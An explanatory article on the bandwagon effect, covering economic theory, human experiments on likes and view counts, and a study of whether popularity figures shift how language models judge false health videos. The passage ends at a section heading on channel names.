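# The bandwagon effect in language models: do view counts and other popularity signals change how models judge content?

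## What a bandwagon effect is and how a model can show one

The bandwagon effect is a shift in judgment towards what others appear to favour, caused by signs of their favour rather than by the content being judged. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have long studied it in shoppers, investors and voters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now check claims, rank products and summarise online discussions, and much of what they read for these tasks comes with a popularity figure. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether view counts, likes and votes can influence a model's judgment as they can a person's.

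Suppose a researcher shows a model the false claim that a glass of celery juice every morning cures high blood pressure. Asked how likely the claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, the model answers 20. In a new conversation, the researcher shows it the same claim with the line "10 million views" added. If the answer rises to 35, the model has shown a bandwagon effect, also called a herd effect. If it falls to 10, popularity has counted against the claim, and the model has shown a reverse bandwagon effect, or snob effect. If it stays at 20, the line made no difference for this claim, though it might for a claim the model is less sure about. A change of a few points may also be chance, because models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

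The claim is false, so the fall to 10 may be an improvement, but that depends on how the same line affects a true claim. The same comparison is needed to interpret a 2026 experiment in which models seemed to grow more sceptical of false health videos as view counts rose.

### From shoppers to ratings

The ideas of a bandwagon effect and a snob effect come from the economics of demand. Leibenstein (1950), in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand*, separated the demand explained by a product's own qualities from the demand that depends on what other buyers do. He defined the bandwagon effect as the extra demand for a good that arises because other people consume it too, and the snob effect as the demand lost for the same reason. The definition can be applied to models by replacing demand with a rating. If the content stays the same and only the popularity figure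 changes, the difference in the rating is the effect. The figure is a form of social proof, which is any sign that other people or agents have viewed, liked, chosen or endorsed something.

The same product can attract people at one level of popularity and repel them at another. *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand* (Granovetter and Soong, 1986) gives the hypothetical example of someone who buys a push-button phone once 20 per cent of his friends have one, but prefers a rotary dial again when 90 per cent do. A model might likewise raise its rating at 10,000 views and lower it at 10 million. An experiment that used only one of those figures would show either a bandwagon effect or its reverse, depending on the figure used.

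### Reasons to follow a crowd

A person may follow a crowd to learn from it. A visitor choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants picks the full one because the people inside may know something about the food. A person may also want to fit in. Leibenstein, quoted in *Some Anomalies Arising from Bandwagons that Impart Upward Sloping Segments* (Gisser, McClure and colleagues, 2009), wrote of buyers who wish to appear to be "one of the boys". A thing can also be worth more when others use it. Granovetter and Soong point out that an empty restaurant is depressing, and that the owner of an unknown brand of computer has trouble finding software.

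A model that reads "10 million views" in a prompt may get useful information from the number, since a model trained on a large part of the internet has read a great deal about what becomes popular there. A wish to fit in is harder to attribute to the model, because the video's viewers can't shun it for dissenting and it has no standing among them to protect. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, think human biases probably pass into models through human-written text and training on human feedback. A model could therefore pick up the habit of deferring to majorities without having any of the motives behind it.

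A phone or a piece of software is more useful to a buyer when many other people own it and many firms support it, so popularity can be a good reason for a model to recommend it. But popularity can be a weak reason for a model to judge a claim true, because the number of people who watched a video about celery juice doesn't affect whether the juice works.

### How sensible people end up in a herd

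Learning from others can go badly wrong even when everybody reasons correctly. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A.

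The second person has a tip for B, but she can tell from the first person's choice that he had a tip for A. The two tips cancel, which leaves her with the 51 per cent chance that A is better, so she goes to A. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third person can't infer her tip from her choice. He is then in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him, although the 100 tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have learned of it, added his own, and gone to B, and everyone after him would have done the same.

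Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out the same idea independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, a person's best action no longer depends on her own information. In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

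Suppose *p* is 0.7, the first two people adopt, and the third has a signal against adopting. She knows that the first person's signal was favourable. The second person's probably was too, though he may have had an unfavourable one and tossed a coin. The probability that both adopt is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the thing is good and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it is bad, a ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour. Her own signal is 7 to 3 against. Together they give odds of about 1.3 to 1 that the thing is good, or a probability of 0.57, so she adopts despite her own signal, and everyone after her adopts too.

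People in a long queue gain little from watching each other. A formula in the review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) implies that the crowd in this example settles on the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a person who consults nobody. If people could see each other's signals and not just their actions, a long queue would almost surely get it right. Real people seem to follow others somewhat less readily than the theory predicts. In *Two Experiments to Test a Model of Herd Behaviour*, laboratory subjects herded less often than Banerjee predicts.

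A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small piece of public news can break it. Crowds held together by a preference for conformity are much sturdier, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that they grow more robust the longer they last. This difference suggests a test for models. If a model raised its rating because the view count seemed informative, telling it that bots produced the views should bring the rating back down. If the rating stays up, the increase looks more like a habit of following popularity.

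Cascades also need coarse choices, where people pick from a few distinct options. The 2021 review explains that when people can choose from a continuous range, each choice usually reveals a little of what the chooser privately knows, and no cascade forms. An agent that can only like a post or skip it faces a coarse choice, while a model that rates a claim from 0 to 100 has something closer to a continuous range. A popularity cue would therefore probably shift the model's rating by degrees rather than make it disregard what it knows about the content.

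### When popularity is evidence, and in which direction

Whether a model ought to respond to a view count at all is a question about probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the count = odds before × (how often true claims reach that count ÷ how often false claims do)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are true, so the prior probability that a claim is true is 0.30. If 10 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones reach a million views, then 30 true and 35 false claims do, and a claim with a million views is true with probability 30/65, or about 0.46. If instead 5 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones reach a million views, the popular group holds 15 true claims and 70 false ones, and the probability drops to 15/85, or about 0.18. If true and false claims are equally likely to reach a million views, the probability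 stays at 0.30 and the view count is no evidence either way.

So it is not an error in itself to judge content more or less favorably because it is popular. Which direction is right depends on the platform and the subject. Granovetter and Soong thought that buyers would seldom read popularity as a sign of low quality, and offered the contrarian investor as an exception. That reading is less far-fetched for online health claims, because a miracle cure makes a more engaging video than advice to eat a balanced diet. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a study of alarming food videos on TikTok, cites earlier research on YouTube in which more than one in four of the most popular COVID-19 videos were misleading. High views therefore don't guarantee truth, but showing whether they make it more or less likely would also require the share of misleading videos among those that few people watched.

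Following the minority can make sense too. *The wisdom of the minority* (Callander and Hörner, 2009) studies people who see only how many others chose each option, and who know that some of them were better informed. For example, two tourists and one local might judge a restaurant in turn, with two for it and one against. If the local had gone first, the tourists would have copied her and the tally would be unanimous. The lone dissenter is therefore probably the local, and a newcomer does well to side with her.

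The size of a model's response to a view count is easier to criticize than its direction. If true claims go viral twice as often as false ones, a model that gives the celery juice claim a probability of 0.01 should raise it to about 0.02 when told the claim went viral. A jump from 0.01 to 0.30 would be justified only if true claims went viral about 42 times as often. The more evidence a model already has about a claim, the less a view count should change its judgment, and a large shift on settled medical fact is hard to defend under any plausible assumption about which claims spread.

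### Views and likes

Engagement metrics are the counts of views, likes, shares, comments or votes that platforms show with a piece of content. They differ in what they indicate about the people counted. A view records exposure, usually before the person has made any judgment, and people also watch things they doubt or despise. A like records some kind of approval, though a viewer may like a health video because it is funny or because she hopes it is true.

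How often viewers like or share a video varies by platform. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compares two Chinese video services, the short-form platform Kuaishou and the more traditional Bilibili, and finds that Kuaishou users like and share less per view. A million views on Kuaishou therefore indicate less approval than a million on Bilibili. Similarly, an experiment that adds "10 million views" to a prompt tests a weaker signal of approval than one that adds "2 million likes", and a model that ignores the first may still follow the second.

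Both kinds of count also leave out people who saw the title and scrolled past. The 2021 review similarly notes that anyone can find out roughly how many Teslas people have bought, but not how many people considered one and decided against it.

### What a sound test needs

The content must be worded identically in both conditions so that only the popularity figure can explain a difference. Malberg and colleagues offer a usable design. For each of 30 biases, they wrote a control prompt and a treatment prompt that differ in one chosen element, filled the shared gaps in both with the same text, and gave the model each prompt in a separate call. Separate calls matter because a model that has already given one answer may repeat it to stay consistent. They tested 20 models across 200 management scenarios and found evidence of every bias in at least some of the models.

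One of those biases, anchoring, can be mistaken for social proof in a test. Anchoring occurs when a number seen just before a judgment pulls the judgment towards it. In one example, the treatment prompt first asks whether a manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent of a budget, and only then asks for the allocation. A cue such as "87 per cent of viewers agree" could raise a 0 to 100 rating in the same way, even if the model gives no weight to the viewers' opinion. This is less of a worry with a cue such as "ten million views", because the number is so far outside the scale.

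The comparison also needs a no-cue baseline, which is the rating the model gives when it sees no popularity information. "0 views" can't serve as the baseline because it is itself a cue, suggesting that nobody was interested. Testing several view counts, such as 100, 10,000, a million and 100 million, can reveal a reversal like the one with push-button phones. It can also show whether the model responds to the amount. If 100 views and 100 million views shift the rating equally, the model is probably reacting only to the presence of a metric. Each prompt needs enough repeated runs to distinguish a shift from the normal variation in the model's answers, and the test needs many claims in case one is unusual.

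Finally, the items must include true claims as well as false ones. Here are some average ratings that a model might give:

| | False claims | True claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No popularity cue | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| High views, model trusts everything more | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| High views, model trusts everything less | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| High views, model tells them apart better | 10 | 85 | 75 |

The gap measures discernment, which is how well a judge separates true from false content, not how trusting the judge is overall. The last two rows look the same on false claims alone, but the model in the third row simply judges all the medical advice to be less credible, including the good advice.

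### Fixed cues and accumulating counts

In the celery juice example, the experimenter makes up the figure of 10 million. A fixed cue like this measures how one model responds to one number. In other experiments the count accumulates. Each agent sees how many earlier agents liked a post, then decides whether to add its own like to the count the next agent sees. The herds described by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch require this feedback from earlier choices to later ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models: social influence on each agent may not produce a cascade if the agents' own choices don't generate the signal they respond to.

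A simple formula shows how feedback can magnify a modest influence. In *The Bandwagon Effect*, Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022) model the chance that the next user likes an item as a weighted average of the true share, meaning the share of people who would like it without knowing others' opinions, and the average rating so far. Suppose the true share is 0.5 and has a weight of 0.2. If the first user likes the item, the second likes it with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. If the first user dislikes it, the probability is 0.1. These errors balance out over many runs, so the expected rating equals the true share. Within a single run, however, the average may take impractically long to return to 0.5, and it may never return if the weight of users' own taste shrinks too far as the crowd grows. An experimenter who lets counts accumulate must therefore run the whole sequence many times, because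 even thousands of agents in one run provide only one independent observation.

Gisser and colleagues stress Leibenstein's view that limited incomes must eventually stop shoppers from responding to each other's purchases. That limit doesn't apply when language-model agents like posts, because a like costs nothing.

A single agent's responses can still predict what a population will do, if the experimenter measures them in the right setting. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. One agent's measured responses were enough to predict how far posts spread in full simulations and what share of initial sharers would tip the network. The prediction failed when the measurement recorded only the fraction of followed accounts that had shared the post, and not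 how many accounts the agent followed. An agent may respond differently to three sharers out of four than to thirty out of forty, even though the fraction is the same.

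## How view and like counts affect what people believe

On average, people find a message slightly more credible when many others seem to have liked or viewed it. But only some experiments found a clear rise in belief, while others, with several hundred participants or more, found none. In one experiment, people chose what to share more wisely when they could see the counts.

Wang, Chu and Huang (2023), in *Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?*, pooled 161 effect sizes from 41 studies and found that bandwagon cues had a small positive effect on perceived credibility. The effect was stronger for marketing messages, for sources without expertise and for participants from collectivistic cultures. It did not vary with features of the cue, such as how deliberate the crowd's action was. The pooled evidence doesn't show that likes persuade people more than views do, even though a like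 takes a decision and a view may not.

Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, found a correlation of 0.13 between social endorsement and credibility, compared with 0.42 for the credibility of the source and 0.47 for the quality of the argument. In an experiment with two equal groups, one shown many likes and one shown few, a correlation of 0.13 would mean a difference of about 6.5 points on a 0 to 100 credibility scale, assuming the ratings had a standard deviation of 25. The effect of the likes themselves is probably smaller, because Ou and Ho included surveys as well as experiments, and the surveys gave stronger correlations.

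### Believing a claim and passing it on

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Some ask participants whether a claim is true, some ask whether a message is credible or persuasive, and others record what people like or share. In a survey experiment with 1,015 people, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) found that participants rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, but that their intentions to share did not follow those ratings. Someone may share a doubtful story because it is funny or to ask friends about it, so more sharing is weak evidence of more belief. The clearest evidence of human herding comes from experiments on votes and music downloads, which measured what people liked or chose, not what they thought was true.

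The setting also affects how often people share posts. *Yourfeed* (2022) describes a simulated social media feed in which 876 participants shared 7.7 per cent of the posts they saw. In an ordinary survey, the rate was 32.5 per cent.

The experiment that most directly links engagement metrics to misinformation measured what people did with articles rather than what they believed. In *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) analysed the behaviour of about 8,600 players of Fakey, an online game that imitates a news feed. Half the articles came from mainstream outlets and half from sites that news and fact-checking organisations had flagged as unreliable. Each article showed a random number, from zero to a million, presented as the number of people who had liked or shared it. Players could share, like, fact-check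 or skip each article. They earned points for sharing or liking the mainstream articles and for fact-checking the others.

As the displayed count rose, players liked and shared articles from unreliable sites more often and fact-checked them less. The rank correlation with the count was 0.97 for liking and sharing and −0.97 for fact-checking, compared with 0.66 and −0.62 for mainstream articles. Avram and colleagues grouped the articles by displayed count, with each group covering a tenfold range, and correlated the groups' average rates with the count. A rank correlation near 1 means that the rate rose at almost every step, but it doesn't measure by how much. For example, sharing rates of 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 per cent in successive groups would give a correlation of 1.

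The players never rated an article's accuracy, but the game told them that sharing or liking an article meant endorsing it and that fact-checking it meant distrusting it. Their actions are therefore better evidence of what they believed than the same clicks would be on a real platform.

### Likes, credibility and uncertainty

In the second of two experiments in *Credibility Perceptions and Detection Accuracy of Fake News Headlines on Social Media* (Luo, Hancock and Markowitz, 2020), people found headlines with many Facebook likes more credible. Luo and colleagues report that this made participants more accurate on real headlines and less accurate on fake ones. Besides raising trust, many likes made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, according to a summary of the project by Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (Stanford PACS).

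*Fake news on Facebook*, an experiment with 239 participants, similarly found that fake news seemed more credible with many likes than with few.

Whether extra trust does harm depends partly on how trusting people already are. Participants in Luo's experiments tended to call headlines fake. *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions* (Tang and Millet, 2026) reports an experiment in which 271 participants judged 60 per cent of posts to be real. A cue that made everything look more credible would offset the bias in Luo's participants and worsen it in Tang and Millet's, but it would not help either group tell real from fake.

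Across Luo's experiments, people were right only about 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so they had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the likes. *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating* (Orticio, Martí and Kidd, 2022) shows how much such knowledge can matter. In its experiment, American adults read 30 statements related to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and misinformation, such as "The earth is flat". They rated how likely each statement was to be true, from 0 to 100, and guessed how many people in 100 believed it.

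Participants then went through the statements again, this time seeing how many of ten survey respondents believed each one. This number roughly matched the participant's own guess for half the statements and was 40 percentage points higher for the other half. Someone who had guessed 19 in 100 would see either two or six believers in ten.

Orticio and colleagues recruited 403 people and analysed the answers of 366. Belief rose by 5.44 points when the number was higher than expected and by 0.46 points when it matched. The difference of about 5 points is a little over a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.365). In a second experiment, which analysed 202 people, the researchers presented the numbers as material for a memory test so that participants would be less likely to guess the study's purpose and answer to suit it. The result was nearly the same, with rises of 6.59 and 1.22 points.

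The surprising number changed the beliefs of uncertain participants most. Orticio and colleagues measured certainty by how far a participant's first rating was from 50. In their statistical model, the number raised belief by 4.93 points at average certainty, and this effect shrank by 2.84 points for each standard deviation of extra certainty. The effect was about 7.8 points for someone one standard deviation less certain than average, and 2.1 points for someone one standard deviation more certain. This is roughly how people should treat a weak piece of evidence under Bayes' rule. Some of the rise could still be anchoring, because "six in ten" is easy to read as 60 on the rating scale.

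Orticio and colleagues suggest that likes and views could work in the same way, by making a belief seem more common than it is. But their participants learned how many people believed the claim. A like count is only weak evidence of that, and a view count is hardly evidence at all. A like count also doesn't show how many people disagree. In the experiment, a 10-point rise in a participant's estimate of how common a belief was was associated with a rise of about 1.6 points in belief. If a like count raised that estimate by only 5 points, belief would rise by less than one point out of 100, which most experiments would not detect.

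### Experiments that found no effect

Hyunyi Cho of Ohio State University and her colleagues ran the human experiment most like the later tests of models on health videos. Grabmeier (2021) describes it in *People are persuaded by social media messages, not view numbers*. The participants were 819 American adults aged 18 to 35, most of whom watched two YouTube videos, either commercials for e-cigarettes or public service announcements against vaping. The page showed a view count of around 10, 100, 100,000 or a million. Participants then reported whether the videos had affected their curiosity about e-cigarettes, their attitude to using them and their openness to trying them.

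The view count had no direct effect on any of this. People were more persuaded by videos they found truthful and believable. The result concerns the appeal of vaping, though, not judgments about whether a particular claim is true. A test for a direct effect could also miss an indirect one, in which a high count makes a video seem more truthful and therefore more persuasive.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 participants each rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines on a scale from 0 to 10. Each headline appeared with no engagement figures or with low, medium or high numbers of likes, shares and comments. Engagement level had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy (*p* = 0.19) or willingness to share (*p* = 0.069). With about 21,000 ratings, the experiment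 could have detected quite a small effect. The reported test implies that engagement level accounted for about 0.02 per cent of the variation in accuracy ratings.

The participants did respond to other cues. Three of the four groups also saw a credibility label, which was either a media-bias rating from Ground News, the same rating reversed, or an assessment by ChatGPT, and all three kinds of label raised perceived accuracy. The labels also limit the result, because readers who see a comment on the news itself may have little reason to look at the likes. Hoq and colleagues offer another explanation, that engagement figures may seem arbitrary outside the platform where people usually see them.

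*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a third null result, from a copy of Reddit's "popular" page. In the study, 585 participants looked at screenshots of ten posts, picked up to three that they wanted to read, and rated posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. Only some participants saw the numbers of upvotes and comments. Showing these numbers had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. It also didn't clearly change which posts people picked, though the estimate was imprecise, ranging from a 23 per cent fall in the odds to a 63 per cent rise. Position on the page had a much larger effect on which posts people picked. The same post had about 40 per cent lower odds of being picked in the bottom half than at the top, but people judged it no less trustworthy there.

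Hiding the upvotes in this experiment did not remove every sign of popularity. The participants were all Reddit users looking at a page of trending posts, so they could assume that every post was popular, and seeing the upvote counts would add little new information. The result is a good guide to what happens when a platform hides the numbers on its trending page, but it doesn't reliably predict how people would judge an unknown post after learning that it had a million upvotes.

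### When visible counts improve what people share

Avram and colleagues showed a number with every article, so they could compare large numbers with small ones but not with no number at all. In *How many others have shared this?*, Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked 628 Americans to browse a simulated feed of 120 posts and indicate which they would consider sharing. One group saw no counts, and the other saw random numbers of likes and shares. The feed contained 90 news items from a pool that was half true and half false, and the rest were opinion pieces and tabloid stories.

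Larger counts led the people who saw them to share more. The average participant shared about 5 per cent of posts, and each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the displayed shares added 0.7 percentage points. The increase was about the same for true and false news. So far, these results match the finding in Avram's experiment that popularity attracts more engagement.

The comparison with the group that saw no counts gives a different picture. The regression coefficients imply approximately these sharing rates for news:

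| | No counts | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| False news | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| True news | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Gap (percentage points) | about 1 | about 2.5 |

People shared about as much news with counts as without them (*p* = 0.23). But the gap between their sharing of true and false news more than doubled (*p* < 0.001), so the counts improved discernment on this measure.

The improvement is puzzling because the numbers were random and so carried no information about which posts were true. Larger numbers raised the sharing of true and false news alike, so the improvement must have come from showing numbers at all. Epstein and colleagues suggest that counts made people more engaged and attentive. In support, they found that a post's apparent truth, as rated by a separate group, predicted sharing more strongly when counts were visible. They did not measure attention, so this explanation remains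 a reasonable guess.

The result is also about sharing, not belief. Participants said what they would consider sharing, with no real audience, and nobody in the main experiment rated a post's accuracy. The gap between true and false news also widened for likes, but not by enough to rule out chance (*p* = 0.107).

Epstein and colleagues' results differ from Avram's in one way that the missing control group cannot explain. In Fakey, the link between high counts and sharing was stronger for unreliable sources, whereas in the simulated feed the effect was the same for true and false news. Epstein and colleagues attribute this difference to the game, which keeps players thinking about accuracy by asking whether they want to fact-check each article. The points may also matter, because players trying to spot unreliable articles have a reason to treat the count as a clue, and will rely on it most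 when the source is unfamiliar.

The two experiments also showed participants counts of very different sizes and defined low-quality news differently. About 69 per cent of the articles in Fakey displayed a figure above 100, and some figures came close to a million. Epstein and colleagues drew the number of likes from a distribution. If its settings refer to natural logarithms, a typical post had about 20 likes and very few had more than 100. They acknowledge that their figures may not match those on real platforms. Epstein and colleagues used individual stories that were true or false, while Avram and colleagues classified whole websites, and an unreliable website can publish an accurate article.

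Avram and colleagues want platforms to reconsider how they display engagement metrics, perhaps by hiding them on some posts. If Epstein's result holds on real platforms, hiding every count could slightly worsen the mix of news that people share. Epstein and colleagues propose reducing the counts shown on unreliable posts, which would fit both experiments better, but they warn that people may stop believing the numbers.

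Some readers may distrust high like counts. Molina, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Reading, Commenting and Sharing of Fake News*, ran an experiment with 171 people browsing a copy of Facebook, and a second study with 284 people to find out why people reacted as they did. They had considered beforehand that many likes might make a provocative story look fake. In the second study, high like counts made readers uneasy, and the unease encouraged them to comment on fake news. This is the closest result in these experiments to a reverse bandwagon effect in people, but a comment can express agreement, doubt or ridicule, so it doesn't establish that the likes reduced belief.

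### What human-like behaviour would look like in a model

A model that behaved like the people in these experiments would trust popular content slightly more. If it were told that a belief was far more common than it had estimated, its rating of that belief on a 0 to 100 scale might rise by about 5 points. A bare view or like count should usually have a smaller effect. The model that raised its rating of the celery juice claim from 20 to 35 would therefore be more swayed by popularity than the average participant. A model that ignored the view count would not be unusual, since Cho's, Hoq's and Chan's participants did much the same.

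The shift should also depend on how sure the model is without any popularity cue. Ratings that start near 50 should move several times as far as ratings that start near 0 or 100. When counts are already shown, increasing them should raise the ratings of true and false content by similar amounts. A model that became more sceptical of false videos as their views rose would differ from the usual human pattern, whether or not its judgments improved.

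Researchers would need to ask the model about sharing and belief separately. A model playing a social media user might repost popular items more often, as people did in Epstein's experiment, without rating those items as more believable.

Comparisons of the effect's size in people and models should use points on the scale, not standardised effects such as *d*. *d* divides the shift by the spread of the answers, and answers usually vary far more between people than between one model's repeated attempts at the same question. A 5-point shift that gives a *d* of 0.37 among people could give a *d* of 2 or more in a model whose answers vary by only a point or two. The most reliable comparison would give people and models the same posts, counts and questions, because people respond differently in a fact-checking game than in an ordinary feed.

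## View counts attached to false health videos

People usually trust popular content slightly more or ignore its popularity. In *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) expected language models, too, to be more likely to believe falsehoods that looked popular. They attached view, like, share and comment counts to false videos about food and health, and asked four models whether the videos contained misinformation. The models rejected the videos more firmly as the counts rose.

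### The videos

Huang and colleagues collected 200 short videos, half of them false and half true, from Kuaishou and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. To find the false ones, they took 100 cases that professional fact-checking channels had debunked and tracked down the original videos. They wrote out the reasoning in each video and compared it with the fact-checkers' evidence, which came from academic papers, national standards, legal documents or common knowledge. Some videos relied on a badly designed or irrelevant experiment, some drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and others made things up.

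For the true half, the researchers looked for promotional or educational videos that made claims verified by Piyao, a Chinese website that refutes rumours.

Only 78 of the videos deal with medicine and lifestyle. The other 122 are about farm produce, processed food, and household chemicals, appliances and materials. One false video warns that the coating on nonstick pans contains toxic substances that build up in the body. Huang and colleagues say this was once true but modern materials have solved the problem, so a model that relies on older information would misjudge the video.

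The two halves also differ in how their claims are worded. Of the false claims, 84 assert something and 16 deny it, while 38 of the true claims are assertions and 62 are denials. A model that rated every positive assertion as doubtful would therefore look fairly good at spotting misinformation. This is not a problem for the popularity test, because it compares each false video with itself.

### What the models saw

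The full study covered eight multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and ByteDance. The popularity test had two versions. In the claim-only version, the model read only the video's central claim, which the researchers had extracted by hand. In the multimodal version, it received a transcript of the speech and up to 32 still frames, normally one for every two seconds of video. The claim-only task is easier because it leaves out the music, demonstrations and other persuasive parts of the video.

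The prompt describes the model as an expert fact-checker whose goal is to identify online misinformation. The model writes an explanation and rates the content from 1 to 7, where 1 means very confident that it has no misinformation, 4 means no confidence either way, and 7 means very confident that it has misinformation.

These instructions warn the model before it sees any content. A chatbot that summarises a user's video feed gets no such warning, so it may respond to view counts differently.

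### How the belief score works

Huang and colleagues convert each rating, *r*, into a belief score:

false video: the larger of (*r* − 4)/3 and 0

true video: the larger of (4 − *r*)/3 and 0

They then multiply by 100, which gives these values:

| Rating | Score if the video is false | Score if the video is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 67 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 33 | 0 |
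| 6 | 67 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 |

A higher belief score on a false video means the model believes the video's claims less, despite the score's name. If a model rates a video about celery juice 5 without a view count and 6 with one, its score rises from 33 to 67 because it trusts the video less when the view count is shown.

A rating of 4 (undecided about a falsehood) and a rating of 1 (fully convinced by it) both earn a score of 0. The score would therefore stay the same if a high view count led a model to trust a false video it had been unsure about.

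A judge who gave every video a 7 would score 100 on the false half and 0 on the true half, for an average of 50. Several models did little better than that on the multimodal input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 71.5, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47.5 and OpenAI's o3 only 35.2. The o3 model scored 54.0 on false videos but 16.3 on true ones, because it avoided confirming that any video was correct. Alibaba's two Qwen models scored about 80 on true videos but less than 25 on false ones, because they tended to accept whatever the videos claimed.

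### Adding the popularity figures

For the popularity test, Huang and colleagues derived reference figures from the ten most-liked false videos: 10 million views, 550,000 likes, 373,000 shares and 50,000 comments. They scaled these figures up and down by powers of ten to make nine levels. The lowest level had 100 views, 5 likes, 3 shares and no comments. The highest had 10 billion views, 550 million likes, 373 million shares and 50 million comments. They gave these figures to GPT-4o, o3, Qwen-VL-Max and Qwen-2.5-VL along with each of the 100 false videos.

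The middle levels are realistic. The median video in the collection had about 9,100 likes, which is between the like counts paired with 100,000 and 1 million views. The highest level is unrealistic, because 10 billion views is more than one for every person on Earth, and 550 million likes is nearly 400 times as many as the collection's most popular video received. A model might reasonably treat such numbers as suspicious in themselves.

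The four figures always rise together, so the test can't show whether the models responded to the views or to the likes.

Huang and colleagues predicted that high popularity would make the models trust even false videos more, which would have lowered the belief scores. Instead, the scores rose for both kinds of input. The researchers suggest that high engagement made the models more confident in the judgments they had already reached. The models may also have become more suspicious of anything popular, and the test cannot rule this out because it included no true videos.

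In their conclusion, however, Huang and colleagues write that the models show "significant Herd Effects". A herd effect would have pulled the models towards the popular videos and made their answers less accurate, but neither happened. The phrase fits only if it means that popularity figures changed the models' answers in either direction. Huang and colleagues are more careful in the abstract, where they give authoritative channel names as their example of a cue that misleads models and do not mention popularity.

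### How large the rise could have been

Huang and colleagues chart the popularity scores without stating the size of the rise, but the chart's axes set some limits on it. The horizontal axis has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, although the experiment had nine popularity levels. The paper does not define level 0, but it is probably the no-cue baseline. The vertical axes fit this reading because they start at 48 for the claim-only input and 20 for the multimodal input, close to the lowest baseline scores of 48.0 and 21.7.

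The same axes end at 68 and 60. If all the scores lie within them, no model's score can have risen by more than the amounts below:

| Model | Claim-only baseline | Largest possible rise | Multimodal baseline | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.3 | 4.7 | 46.0 | 14.0 |
| o3 | 64.0 | 4.0 | 54.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 52.3 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 48.0 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 35.3 |

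These are upper limits, and the true figures may be much smaller. With 100 videos, raising one video's rating from 5 to 6 adds a third of a point to the average, so a rise of 5 points could come from 15 videos that each moved up one step.

GPT-4o's rise can also be compared with the normal variation in its answers. Huang and colleagues ran the model five times without popularity figures. On false videos, it averaged 61.6 with the claim-only input (standard deviation 0.98) and 46.6 with the multimodal input (standard deviation 2.22). The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run, so a gap of less than roughly 3 points for claims, or 6 points for multimodal input, could easily be chance.

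For GPT-4o with the claim-only input, that leaves a narrow range of detectable effects. The baseline of 63.3 was the highest of the five runs, and the largest possible rise from their average is 6.4 points. An effect of less than 3 points would be hard to tell from noise in a single comparison. A steady rise across all nine levels would be better evidence than any single gap, because chance would have to raise the score at every step.

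Changes unrelated to popularity can move the score by a similar amount. When Huang and colleagues varied GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, its claim-only score on false videos ranged from 56.7 to 63.3. The popularity test used a temperature of zero where a model allowed it, which avoided this source of variation.

The published claim-only results are also inconsistent. GPT-4o's overall score on false videos is 63.3, but in a breakdown by subject its highest score is 60.3 and the other three are below 40. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so either the overall score or the breakdown must be wrong or mislabelled. The error may not affect the popularity test, but it is another reason not to read much into a difference of a few points.

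The evidence therefore supports the direction of the result more strongly than its size. If a bandwagon effect had made these models much worse at rejecting false health claims, their scores would have fallen, but they did not.

### Channel names had the opposite effect

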